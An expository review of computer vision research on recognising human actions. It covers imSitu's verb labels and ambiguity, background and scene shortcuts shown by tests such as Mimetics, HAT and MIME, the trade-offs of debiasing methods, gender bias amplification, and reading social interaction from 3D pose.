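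Workers chose the pictures for these thick verbs from search results for phrases containing the verb, accepting 6.6 per cent of candidates on average. They never had to decide whether a row of raised arms, seen without a caption, was a vote. Pictures in which the vote was hard to make out were presumably among the 93 per cent they rejected.

### What annotators could write down

For each remaining picture, workers chose the most specific noun that fitted each role. Yatskar and colleagues told them to leave a role empty if they could not reasonably infer what filled it from the image. This sensibly discourages guessing, but it gives the symbol for an empty role, ∅, two meanings. In a picture of a boy jumping off a cliff into a lake, the obstacle is ∅ because there is nothing to jump over. If a woman holds out a plate to someone outside the photograph, the beneficiary of "offering" is ∅ because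 nobody can tell who it is. Both cases get the same symbol, so a model trained on them cannot learn to distinguish an absent participant from an unseen one.

The workers reached majority agreement on 76.8 per cent of roles, and on 81.5 per cent when the place role is excluded. The second figure rises to 89.9 per cent if nouns up to three steps apart in WordNet's hierarchy, such as "girl" and "person", count as matching, so a little under half of the remaining disagreement was about how specific to be. Two empty answers also count as agreement. Yatskar and colleagues used an algorithm to discard work from annotators who looked unreliable, which may also have raised the figures. The percentages are good evidence that people can name visible participants consistently, but not that they would agree on the verb.

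### Several verbs for one picture

imSitu gives each image one verb, and the usual classifier treats the 504 verbs as mutually exclusive. Lin and colleagues object that a single classroom scene can be teaching, lecturing, studying and writing at once.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let x_i be one of m training images, f(x_i) the model's scores for the 504 verbs, each between 0 and 1, and y_i a list of 504 ones and zeros with a one for every verb that fits. The full-label loss is

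R_full(f) = (1/m) Σ_i L(f(x_i), y_i)

where L adds up a penalty for each verb, and the penalty grows as the score moves away from the correct one or zero. With binary cross-entropy, a common choice, the penalty is −ln p for a verb that fits and −ln(1 − p) for one that does not, where p is the model's score. imSitu doesn't contain y_i. It contains only z_i, which has a single one, for the annotated verb, and zeros everywhere else. Training therefore has to use the single-positive loss

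R_partial(f) = (1/m) Σ_i L(f(x_i), z_i)

in which every verb that fits but has no label counts as a mistake. The table works this out for two invented models and the classroom picture, counting only the four verbs that fit.

| Model's scores | Loss with all four verbs labelled | Loss with only "teaching" labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all four verbs | 0.42 | 7.01 |
| 0.9 for "teaching", 0.1 for the other three | 7.01 | 0.42 |

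The single-positive loss is lower for the model that missed three of the verbs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the full-label loss should generally be lower than the single-positive loss, but the second row shows that this depends on the model. The ordinary classifier is stricter still, because its scores must add up to one, so four equally good verbs can get at most a quarter each.

To find out how common the problem is, Lin and colleagues first ran a pilot with 500 images. They sorted imSitu's verbs into ten groups by how accurately an existing model recognised them, then drew one verb from each group and 50 pictures for each verb. Two expert annotators marked every verb that fitted each picture, and a third checked the results. The annotators accepted most of the verbs that the model had been marked wrong for predicting. The verbs with the lowest accuracy also shared their pictures with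 the most other verbs. "Launching", on which the model scored 88 per cent, overlapped with few others, while "wetting", on which it scored zero, overlapped with many.

The researchers then relabelled all 25,200 images in the test set. A classifier picked 100 candidate verbs for each image, and language models ranked them using automatic captions. Eight annotators marked all the verbs that fitted, and two experts cross-checked the work. The median image ended up with four verbs, and one image had 21. Because annotators chose from a list that models had drawn up and ordered, the new labels may favour verbs that models already find. The effect is probably small, since on the pilot images the 100 candidates included 98 per cent of the verbs that people had chosen unaided.

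The researchers' own method, GE-VerbMLP, starts from CLIP's image features and adds a graph network and adversarial training. The graph network links each verb to the few verbs with the most similar FrameNet definitions, so that the model's representation of "wetting" can use information from "watering". Adversarial training slightly alters the training inputs in the direction that most increases the error, and requires the model to get the altered versions right as well. The researchers scored the result by mean average precision, which is high when, for each verb, the model ranks the images that fit it near the top. Mean average precision rose from 53.8 to 57.0 per cent, while top-1 accuracy, the older measure, went from 48.6 to 48.3 per cent.

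Over a third of the gain came from a simpler change, which was to replace the ordinary classifier's loss with binary cross-entropy, so that a higher probability for one verb no longer means lower probabilities for the others. This alone raised the score to 55.1 per cent. Much more of the problem remains than any of these changes removed, as one would expect when training still gives the model only one correct verb per picture.

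A longer list of verbs also leaves out why those verbs fit the same picture. "Crying" and "weeping" are near-synonyms. "Teaching" and "lecturing" can describe the same act, while "studying" describes what other people in the room are doing. "Loading" and "unloading", which Lin and colleagues give as an extreme case of overlap, exclude each other. The man beside the open van is doing one or the other, but the photograph doesn't show which. Marking both verbs as correct avoids penalizing a reasonable answer, but it also records uncertainty about which action is happening as if both were.

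Human-object interaction detection has the same problem. *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025) shows a person in mid-step beside an aeroplane who could be boarding or exiting. The standard benchmark, HICO-DET, accepts only one of these answers. On HICO-DET, general vision-language models scored around 15 per cent and the best specialised systems just under 50. The researchers then built four-option questions that could have several correct answers, and excluded wrong options that were arguably right. On these questions the larger vision-language models matched the specialised systems and sometimes beat them, so much of the earlier gap came from which answers HICO-DET accepted. But some of the gap reflected real weaknesses in the vision-language models. When several actions were correct, they tended to name one and miss the rest, and they often attributed a neighbour's action to the target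 person.

Newer systems can avoid the first of these errors by checking each action separately. *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) gives an example where the system finds a book that the initial detection missed, then verifies "hold" and "read" independently for the same person and book.

### Pictures that people are unsure about

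A dataset can handle ambiguous images, like the one of the man beside the van, by recording how sure people are of what they show. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) built the SQUID-E dataset to do this, and describe it in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*. They argue that photographs on the web are unusually clear because people publish the ones that show their subject well. They therefore took frames from YouTube videos of 20 kinds of event, such as weddings, parades and medical procedures. The full video shows what the event was, even when a single frame doesn't. For 1,800 of the dataset's 12,000 images, annotators used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, how confident they were that the frame came from a given kind of event, and each of these images has six ratings.

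Sanders and colleagues tested three situation recognition models on the frames from parades and protests, the two rated events that are also verbs in imSitu. The table shows CoFormer's results as percentages.

| People's average confidence in the correct event | Correct verb ranked first | Correct verb among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 58 | 91 |
| 60–80 | 23 | 82 |
| 40–60 | 22 | 58 |
| 20–40 | 13 | 42 |
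| 0–20 | 2 | 9 |

The bottom row is weak evidence against the model, since people also thought those frames came from something else. The second row is stronger evidence, because people clearly favoured the right answer. The model usually ranked the right verb in its top ten out of 504, but ranked it first less than a quarter of the time. It was trained on clear pictures and had learned what an obvious protest looks like, but it had trouble with a partial view of one. The tests covered only two kinds of event and models from 2020 to 2022, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

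Training on ambiguous frames improved accuracy on those frames but reduced it on clear photographs. In a test with four kinds of event, a network trained on clear photographs got 61 per cent of the SQUID-E frames and 93 per cent of clear photographs right. The same kind of network trained on SQUID-E got 70 per cent of the SQUID-E frames and 71 per cent of clear photographs right.

The ratings also show why annotators disagree. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.67. When five of them rated some of the same images again five months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at only 0.79, so part of the disagreement comes from individuals being inconsistent. Sanders and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to differences in where people look, what they know and how they turn a hunch into a number. One frame comes from the wedding of Princess Ayako of Japan, and annotators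 who had followed the news or knew Japanese wedding customs would probably have been surer of what it showed. A majority vote would give an annotator with that knowledge no more weight than each of the other five.

### What counts as an action

Choosing verbs is harder because the field has not agreed on what counts as an action. Gutha (2025), in *The Datasets Behind Human Action Recognition in Computer Vision Research*, read 1,320 papers from the three leading computer vision conferences and catalogued the 967 video datasets they used or mentioned. Only two of the papers tried to define "action". Without a definition, dataset builders drew their own boundaries. One sports dataset counts a basketball dribble as a single action, though the player is also running, which other datasets list separately. Students who were asked to collect clips of everyday actions for HMDB51, one of the most used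 datasets, included "sword fighting" alongside "chewing" and "drinking".

Both papers that defined an action borrowed Davidson's idea that actions are intentional. Luo, Cheong and Tran (2015), in *Actionness-assisted Recognition of Actions*, therefore concluded that falling to the floor is normally not an action and does not belong in HMDB51 unless the person fell on purpose. Gutha replies that this would exclude some of the events that systems most need to recognise, such as a pedestrian tripping in front of a self-driving car or a patient having a seizure in hospital.

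Gutha is right about what systems should detect, but that doesn't make a fall an action. A dataset can include falls as events without settling whether they are actions. The more practical problem is that the single label "falling" covers both a patient who collapses and a footballer who dives to win a penalty, so it doesn't train a model to tell them apart. Luo and colleagues admit that simple motion features offer no easy way to distinguish voluntary from involuntary movement. They instead used substitutes for intention, such as sudden changes of direction, repetition, and synchronized movements like two hands reaching out for a handshake. Seizure jerks are also sudden and repetitive, so these cues would probably include one of the involuntary movements that the definition was meant to exclude.

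Gutha proposes defining an action as "observable human movement that conveys meaningful behavior in a given context". This definition excludes meditating, which on video looks the same as sitting, and includes raising a hand to ask a question in a classroom or to stop traffic. It suits the field's uses better than Davidson's definition, but it relies on context that most action labels don't record. It is also unclear whether a seizure "conveys" anything.

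*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) examined how the creators of computer vision datasets describe their work. It found that creators prized efficiency, universality and impartiality, and gave less weight to the circumstances in which data was produced and to positionality, which is how the backgrounds of creators and annotators shape what they see. Creators typically present annotation as objective and use quality control to make annotators consistent. This is reasonable when an annotator has misread the instructions, but it also discards the answer of an annotator who recognised something the others missed. The study relied on what creators published, and conference papers have little room for such detail, so some creators may have taken more care than they reported.

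### What reliable labels cost

People who need a scene described often want the words that tests of visual reliability tend to remove. *Meeting in the Middle*, a Microsoft study (Kuzminykh and Rintel, 2019), looked at how computer vision might help visually impaired people follow work meetings. Machine vision could label people, poses and gaze direction. Ten visually impaired employees said in interviews that they wanted to know whether colleagues were bored, attentive or confused. They regarded this as objective information that they would interpret for themselves.

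In a second study, 15 people watched silent clips of meetings and described them for an imaginary visually impaired listener. They used verbs such as "listen", "pay attention" and "be engaged", and one said that a woman was listening to two other people. To support that claim, a system would have to combine several glances over time. imSitu has no verb for looking, watching or listening, though it has "staring" and "ignoring". Kuzminykh and Rintel present these results as preliminary and don't report whether the descriptions were correct or whether the narrators agreed.

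The best argument for imSitu's approach is that it labels visible verbs, which people can check. If two narrators disagree about whether a woman in an image is engaged, a model trained on their answers learns noise, and nobody can score it fairly. Yatskar and colleagues collected their labels for about $80 per verb, or some $40,000 for the whole dataset. Marking every verb that fits every training image would take about 38 million yes-or-no judgements. The labels also gave researchers a common test for a decade, and without one they could not have measured how much verb recognition had improved.

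Because of this filtering, the agreement figures apply only to the verbs and pictures that passed, and don't show how well people or models would do on the ones that failed. The label vocabulary limits learning less in systems built on CLIP or a language model, because the captions and other text they were trained on already included "thinking" and "listening". But imSitu doesn't count those words as correct answers, and fine-tuning on it trains the systems to choose from its 504 verbs.

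Cost is also a weaker argument than it was in 2016. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, automatic ranking cut the list of plausible verbs from 504 to about 21 per image while keeping 85 per cent of the verbs people had chosen. Cheaper annotation could bring back "fanning" and better instructions could bring back "blanching", but neither would help much with "thinking", because the photograph would still show only a man with his chin on his hand.

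## How scenes and objects stand in for the action

A training label names the action in a clip but does not mark which part it refers to. If nearly every clip labelled "swimming" shows a pool, a classifier can learn to recognise the pool and ignore the swimmer. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts "swimming" when people play football near a swimming pool.

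Suppose 100 training clips contain a pool and 98 of them show swimming. A classifier that detects only water, and predicts swimming whenever it does, gets 98 right. To get the other two right, it would have to learn how arms and legs move, which is much harder, and with so few errors left, training barely pushes it in that direction. Water is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data without being the action itself. The result is background bias, the tendency to predict the action usually seen in a setting instead of the one being performed.

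Networks learn from pixels, which adds to the problem. People at the pool see players, a ball and a game, but a network receives a grid of pixel values for each frame. Training strengthens any pattern in those values that predicts the label, even one that no person would notice. Water may cover half the frame for the whole clip, while a kick lasts a fraction of a second and changes few pixels.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the shortcut. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, point out that test clips usually come from the same collection as the training clips, so a shortcut that works in training also works in testing. Collecting more clips in the same way doesn't help either.

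### Taking away the people or the props

Researchers have exposed the shortcut by removing the people from videos. He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, tested whether the actions in UCF101, a standard video dataset, could be identified from the background alone, and found a clear effect. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, ran a larger test on Kinetics, a dataset of 400 actions with about 240,000 training clips. They put grey boxes over everyone their software detected and trained a network on what was left. On ordinary clips it scored 65.7 per cent, against 74.5 per cent for the same network trained on uncovered clips. Training with the people hidden even improved accuracy on some actions, such as "long jump", where it rose from 62 to 72 per cent, presumably because the network relied more on the sandpit.

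The grey boxes may have missed some people. The software found nobody in 15.3 per cent of Kinetics clips, often because only a head or a hand was visible. But a few missed heads and hands can hardly explain a score so close to the original.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez also did the reverse, keeping the movement and removing the props and places. Their Mimetics dataset has 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, all recognisable to a human observer. The ordinary video network got 8.6 per cent right. When someone mimed playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth, it predicted "massaging back", probably because the table looked like a massage table. A network that used body-pose features got 14.2 per cent right.

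Background bias only partly explains why both scores are so low. The networks had to choose among 400 labels, including several kinds of eating. When the researchers trained the pose network on the 50 mimed actions alone, its score rose to 25.1 per cent. Mime artists also exaggerate their actions, and the pose network recognised only 5.4 per cent of their clips, compared with 17.8 per cent of those by other people.

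### People on the wrong background

Mimes are scarce, so Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, built their test clips by software. Their toolkit, HAT, cuts the person out of one Kinetics clip, erases the people from another and fills the gaps, and then pastes the first person into the second scene. If the person comes from a clip of action A and the scene from a clip of action B, two measures show which of them the model followed:

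swap human accuracy = clips labelled A / all swapped clips

swap background error = clips labelled B / all swapped clips

All 74 models, released between about 2016 and 2022, followed the background more often than the person. Their average swap human accuracy was 16.8 per cent, and their average swap background error was 29.5 per cent.

Crude editing could also lower scores, so HAT includes a control in which the new background comes from another clip of the *same* action. One of the stronger models scored 78.1 per cent on the original clips, 69.6 per cent in this control and 18.2 per cent with random backgrounds. The editing therefore accounts for a small part of the drop and the mismatched scene for most of it. A more serious problem is that HAT counts anything a person holds as background, so a person drinking coffee loses the mug. Some of the errors blamed on the scene therefore come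 from removing an object that belongs to the action.

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, applied the two measures to newer kinds of model. CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images and greatly improved situation recognition, labelled 4.32 per cent of the swapped clips with the person's action and 15.07 per cent with the background's. It gave neither label for the other 81 per cent, partly because it accepts only still images, so the researchers gave it the middle frame of each clip, which often shows little of the movement.

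The averages combine very different results for different backgrounds. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP labelled 89.09 per cent of clips "presenting weather forecast" and correctly labelled the person's action in 3.64 per cent. When it came from a clip of someone playing the clarinet, CLIP never predicted "playing clarinet". Weather maps appear in few other kinds of video, whereas people play the clarinet in many kinds of room.

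The researchers also tested InternVL3, a family of video-language models from 2025. They gave each model five possible answers: the person's action, the action associated with the background and three unrelated actions. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of Slow-Only, a conventional video classifier.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
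| Slow-Only | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7 | 48.4 |

The larger InternVL3 model chose the person's action almost as often as the background's. Making the model bigger raised the rate at which it chose the person's action but hardly changed the rate for the background's, while giving it more frames improved both. These scores look far better than the earlier ones mainly because of the multiple-choice format. Slow-Only scored 6.3 per cent on Mimetics with 400 labels and 57.6 per cent with five options. Answer options also give a language model hints it can use without watching the video.

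### A mime with a controlled setting

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of cut-out people by using animation. For the MIME benchmark, two actors mimed everyday and sporting actions in a motion-capture studio. The researchers transferred the movements to computer-generated characters, which they could place in front of any picture and show from any angle. They kept 86 performances of 47 kinds of action, each in ten versions. A basketball shot, for example, appears on a blank background, on a basketball court and in a living room.

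Sixty people at the University of Southern California took the same test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and models had to name the action in their own words.

| | Blank background | Matching background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |

The background made almost no difference to people's scores, but one that matched the action more than doubled both models' scores. When choosing among four answers, people scored 99.6 per cent on the blank background and Gemini scored 52.3 per cent. The models were nearly perfect in this format on ordinary footage of the same actions, with props and settings.

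To see where Gemini went wrong, Cho and colleagues asked it to describe the movement before answering. On the blank background, its description was partly correct 54 per cent of the time and completely wrong 16 per cent of the time. In another 13 per cent of cases, it described the movement correctly but named the wrong action, for example mistaking a baseball pitch for bowling. So its main weakness was in recognising what the body did, rather than in interpreting it. A misleading background caused a different kind of error, as when Gemini mistook a climber in front of a concert hall for someone conducting an orchestra.

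MIME's selection of clips favours human viewers, because the researchers kept only mimes that at least two of three of them had recognised. Animation may also be unfamiliar to models trained mostly on real footage. Three worked examples raised GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score on the blank background from 41.9 to 74.4 per cent, so part of the gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the test, although its free-answer score fell slightly. Both models in the table date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are good evidence of how the shortcut works but not of how current models would score.

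### What the remedies gain and lose

The most direct remedy is to change the training data. REPAIR, the method of Li and Vasconcelos, first measures how much of the label a still frame gives away:

bias = 1 − R / H

H is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, and R is the average error, measured on the same scale, of the best simple classifier that sees only features of still frames. The bias is one when those features fully determine the label (R is zero) and zero when they are useless (R equals H). REPAIR then weights each clip, giving more weight to those the still-frame classifier gets wrong, and keeps the clips with the highest weights. It tends to remove clips of billiards, because the table is obvious in a still frame.

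Training a network on the best three-quarters of Kinetics raised its mean average precision from 61.5 to 63.5 per cent on 12 actions from a dataset drawn largely from films. That is a small improvement for discarding a quarter of the data. Resampling also can't add combinations that nobody has filmed, such as football beside a pool. *RESOUND* (2018) instead collected new footage, which is more expensive. Its Diving48 dataset has over 18,000 clips of 48 kinds of competitive dive. Every clip has a pool, so the pool doesn't help identify the dive.

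A second group of methods keeps the dataset unchanged but discourages the network from relying on what a single frame shows. Bahng and colleagues trained a video network to produce features statistically independent of those from a network that processes one frame at a time. On a ten-action subset, accuracy rose from 54.5 to 55.8 per cent on Kinetics and from 18.9 to 22.4 per cent on Mimetics.

StillMix, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, developed, finds frames that a single-frame network classifies confidently and blends them into unrelated videos:

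new clip = λ × original clip + (1 − λ) × still frame

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new clip keeps the original label. For example, a semi-transparent golf course may appear over a clip of someone walking that is still labelled "walking", which makes golf courses a less reliable cue.

Li and colleagues also showed that shortcuts can come from the foreground as well as the background. They put moving people on unrelated backgrounds, then froze one frame of each altered clip. A model that still recognises the action in the frozen version must be using clothing, equipment or posture. The table gives their results for one network on Kinetics, in per cent. FAME is an earlier method that replaces backgrounds during training.

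| Training | Original clips | New background | New background, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 |

FAME did best on new backgrounds, but its score on frozen clips also rose, which suggests that the network had partly switched from relying on the background, such as a golf course, to relying on clothing, such as golf clothes. StillMix reduced both kinds of shortcut with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, though training took about 8 per cent longer. But a lower score on frozen clips is not always better. A photograph of someone upside down on their hands is good evidence of a handstand, and a method that penalises every correct answer from a still frame also discourages the network from using such evidence.

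Separating static from dynamic features has produced a clearer trade-off between reducing background bias and keeping ordinary accuracy. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) trained two networks together, one limited mainly to static cues and the other pushed to share as little information with it as possible. Some versions also penalized the second network if its features revealed the type of place shown in the clip. On 32 Kinetics actions in which frame order matters, the version with the lowest background error reduced that error from 36.3 to 27.5 per cent and raised swap human accuracy from 9.6 to 15.0 per cent, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80.9 to 69.5 per cent. On UCF101, the same version lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy. Oddly, the larger loss came on actions chosen because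 movement matters, which suggests that the penalty removed more than information about scenery.

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of isolating the person, using 50 Kinetics actions. The scores are again percentages.

| Input and training | Ordinary clips | Person's action | Background's action | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Person only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
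| Full frame and person, two branches | 52.2 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Full frame, with swapped backgrounds added in training | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Two branches, with swapped backgrounds added in training | 39.7 | 24.3 | 7.7 | 9.1 |

Showing the network only the person almost eliminated background errors but halved ordinary accuracy. The two-branch network improved on every measure, but only by a few points. Adding swapped backgrounds in training reduced the bias much more, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy, modestly for the single network and sharply for the two-branch one.

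Users of a large video-language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to consider only the person, which lowered its background error by 4.75 percentage points. They then had another model write 20 prompts, revising each based on the previous one's scores. The best prompt lowered the error by 9.85 points. Choosing the best of 20 overstates the gain a little, but the result suggests that the model could use the movement better than it did by default.

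### Gender as a shortcut

A model can also use the person in the picture as a shortcut. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) took the imSitu images with a man or a woman as agent and calculated, for each verb, the percentage in which the agent was a man. For cooking, it was 33 per cent in the training images but 16 per cent in the predictions of a conditional random field trained on those images.

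This kind of amplification raises a model's accuracy. If a cook's face is hidden and two in three cooks are women, "woman" is the better guess for that image. The same is true of every similar image, so a model that always makes the best guess will label all such cooks as women.

Zhao and colleagues changed how the model chose its answers without retraining it. They adjusted its scores step by step to bring the proportion of men for each verb, across all the test images, close to the proportion in the training data. Men then made up 20 per cent of the predicted cooks. Across all verbs, average amplification fell by about 40 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the method aims only to reproduce the skew of the training data, and it can change the label on a cook without any better evidence of who is in the picture.

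In a follow-up, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that models amplified the association with gender about as much as before, even when each label appeared equally often with men and women. They attribute this to other, unlabelled features in the images that correlate with gender.

MIME provides some evidence on more recent models. Cho and colleagues replaced the male character with a female one making identical movements. Without worked examples, the six models' multiple-choice scores changed by 2.3 to 5.8 points, some up and some down. On 86 clips that is a difference of two to five answers, which could easily be chance. The test also measures only accuracy, so a model could score equally well on both characters and still predict "cooking" more often for the woman when its confidence was low.

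### When the setting is part of the action

Context is legitimate evidence of an action. Anyone who sees two people with rackets on either side of a net is right to expect tennis. Li and Vasconcelos write that bias is not negative in itself. Results from the network given only the person show how much accuracy depends on the surroundings.

The objection is correct, and probability theory shows how far it goes. If a given action looks much the same wherever it happens, then

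P(action | movement, scene) ∝ P(movement | action) × P(action | scene)

The second factor is that the scene is legitimate evidence about the action. Suppose a pool makes swimming 99 times as likely as football, but the movement in the clip is 1,000 times as likely in football as in swimming. Football is then about ten times as likely as swimming. A model that answers "swimming" is wrong because it gives the movement too little weight, not because it considers the pool.

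The formula gives a different result for the woman at the edge of the street. Her arm follows the same path whether she is greeting a friend or hailing a taxi, so the first factor cancels out and only the scene distinguishes the two actions. In cases like hers, the setting changes what the movement means, whereas at the pool it only replaced the movement as a cue.

One can distinguish the two roles by changing the setting, keeping the movement the same, and checking whether the correct label changes. Bahng and colleagues define bias as a cue that can change without changing the correct label, as when a frog is moved from a swamp to a desert. Football beside a pool is likewise still football. But a raised arm that is a bid in an auction room is not a bid at a bus stop. HAT gives every pasted figure its original label, which is reasonable for "ice skating" but doubtful for "presenting weather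 forecast", because a presenter pasted into a kitchen is just a person in a suit waving.

Removing the shortcut may therefore also damage the understanding of context, depending on the method and the labels. StillMix might blend an auction room into a clip of someone stretching and keep the label "stretching". This suits a model that labels only movements, but it is bad training for one that must also label "bidding". The scene penalty in the study by Kobayashi and colleagues goes further, because it pushes information about the place out of the features that a later stage would need to interpret the action. Networks with two branches at least keep the full frame available. *DEVIAS* (2023) learns separate representations of the action and the scene and scores both, so a model is not rewarded for discarding the scene to recognise movements. Even then, recognising "arm raised" and "auction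 room" separately does not establish that the person raised an arm in answer to the auctioneer.

The published scores don't show how much harm the remedies do. When ordinary accuracy falls after training on swapped backgrounds, the network may have stopped using a shortcut, a legitimate expectation or a setting that was part of the action, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would use two pairs of clips. The answer should stay the same for football on a pitch and beside a pool, but change for a raised arm at an auction and at a bus stop. A model that had only learned to ignore its surroundings would pass on the first pair and fail on the second.

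## How interaction is read from bodies

A network loses accuracy when it is given only the person, without the background, but people can recognise actions from far less information. In experiments psychologists have run since the 1970s, viewers can recognise complex actions from only moving dots at the joints of a body. When two bodies are in view, people can often see at once whether the two are comforting, competing with or ignoring each other.

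People recognise an action partly from the other person's body. Someone who leans forward with both arms out might be about to hug, catch or push, and the other person's body usually shows which. In *Interpreting Social Actions*, Gonzalez and Feldman (2026) used software to extract the joints from videos of two people and displayed them as dots or stick figures. Each of 145 observers watched 24 of these clips, some with both people and some with only one, and described the action in their own words. Observers agreed more with each other when they saw both people, and when one was missing they sometimes settled on a different action. On average, though, their descriptions were about equally close to those of a separate group who had seen the full interaction, whether they saw one person or both. Removing a partner therefore probably changes the meaning of some actions, but not most.

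People can read interaction even without seeing bodies. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched simple shapes move around a simulated world and judged how two of them were related and what goal each had. They were right about the relation 89 per cent of the time and about the goal 78 per cent.

### Scenes are easier than relations

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision models encode what people see in 250 three-second clips of two people in everyday social situations. At least ten people had rated each clip on scales such as how large the scene is, how much the two people face each other, and whether they are communicating or acting jointly. The clips and ratings came from *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral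 visual pathway* (McMahon, Bonner and Isik, 2023), which found that the brain represents social actions in increasingly abstract steps.

The models did not have to produce ratings themselves. For every clip, a network computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the input. A regression turns these numbers into a predicted rating by giving each one a weight and adding them up:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

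The researchers fitted the weights on 200 clips, predicted the ratings of the other 50, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. With about 4,700 numbers per clip and only 200 clips, an ordinary regression could fit the training clips perfectly and fail on new ones. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimise

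Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + α Σ w²

where the second term penalises large weights. The score shows whether the embedding contains the information in a form that simple addition can use. A network could hold the same information in a more tangled form and still score badly.

Many of the 348 image models and eight video models predicted the size of the scene about as well as the agreement between human raters allows. They mostly fell well short on the social ratings, and neither architecture nor number of parameters made a clear difference. The best score on every social and action rating came from a language model given only captions of the clips. One such model scored 0.71 on joint action, compared with 0.32 for the largest CLIP model tested. The same CLIP model scored 0.78 on facing, compared with 0.54 for the caption model, so vision models do capture some social information.

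The caption result is less surprising than it looks, because the captions were written by people who had watched the clips. Garcia and colleagues had asked them to describe the "actions and interactions", so a caption might already contain the word "talking". The result does show that the social information is easy to use once a person has put it into words. Shuffling the words of the captions made no significant difference to most ratings but lowered the scores for joint action, where it presumably matters who is doing what to whom.

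### Twelve numbers for two people

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, suspected that the networks lacked usable information about the two bodies' depth and facing direction. They tested this with 351 networks on the same silent clips.

1. Pose software fits a three-dimensional body model to each person in every frame and gives the positions of 45 joints. A second program corrects the depth, because the first places children too far from the camera.
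2. Averaging the joints over the clip's 90 frames gives 45 joints × 3 coordinates × 2 people, or 270 numbers.
3. A short calculation reduces these to 12 numbers, six per person. Three give the position of the point between the eyes (x, y, z), and three give the direction of the face (dx, dy, dz).
4. A ridge regression predicts people's ratings from the joints, from the 12 numbers, from a network's embedding, or from the embedding and the 12 numbers together.

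The pose software failed on 26 clips, for instance when one person hid the other, leaving 177 for training and 47 for testing. The table shows differences in correlation, averaged over the networks.

| Rating | Lead of the 270 joint numbers over the average network | Gain from adding the 12 numbers to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Distance between the people | 0.05 | 0.08 |
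| Facing each other | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Physical interaction | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The joints beat 99 per cent of the networks on facing, the only rating for which their lead was statistically significant. Adding the 12 numbers produced significant gains for all five ratings. The largest gain, 0.29 for facing, is perhaps the least informative, since whether two people face each other is nearly a geometric fact and the 12 numbers describe the geometry. The gain of 0.15 for communicating is more informative, because communication depends on more than geometry.

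Reducing 270 numbers to 12 lowered the correlation by only 0.03 on average. Dropping the depth coordinates as well, leaving only x, y, dx and dy for each person, lowered it by 0.29 compared with the full joints. Two faces that almost touch in the picture may belong to a couple about to kiss or to a commuter and a stranger ten metres behind, and these cases cannot be distinguished directly without depth.

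Qin and Isik also ran the regression on the internal layers of the pose network. These layers did worse than the average vision network, even though the pose network computes the joint positions from them. At least in that network, the information seems to be present, but mostly in a form that a simple regression can't use.

They conclude that human social perception depends on explicit three-dimensional pose. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about networks, because nobody altered the poses to see whether the ratings changed. People may rely on something that merely accompanies facing, such as eye contact. Averaging the frames also discards the order of events, so a person who steps towards another and one who backs away along the same path get the same 12 numbers. None of the 12 describes the arms, so for the woman at the edge of the street, they would include that she faces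 a driver some metres away, but not that she has raised her arm.

The direction in the 12 numbers comes from the nose, head and neck, not from the eyes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, found that vision-language models also use the head in place of the eyes. They asked people and models which object someone in a picture was looking at, and in some pictures the head pointed at a different object. The models did much worse than people, mainly because they followed the direction of the head. A small training experiment suggested that the cause was the data rather than the architecture.

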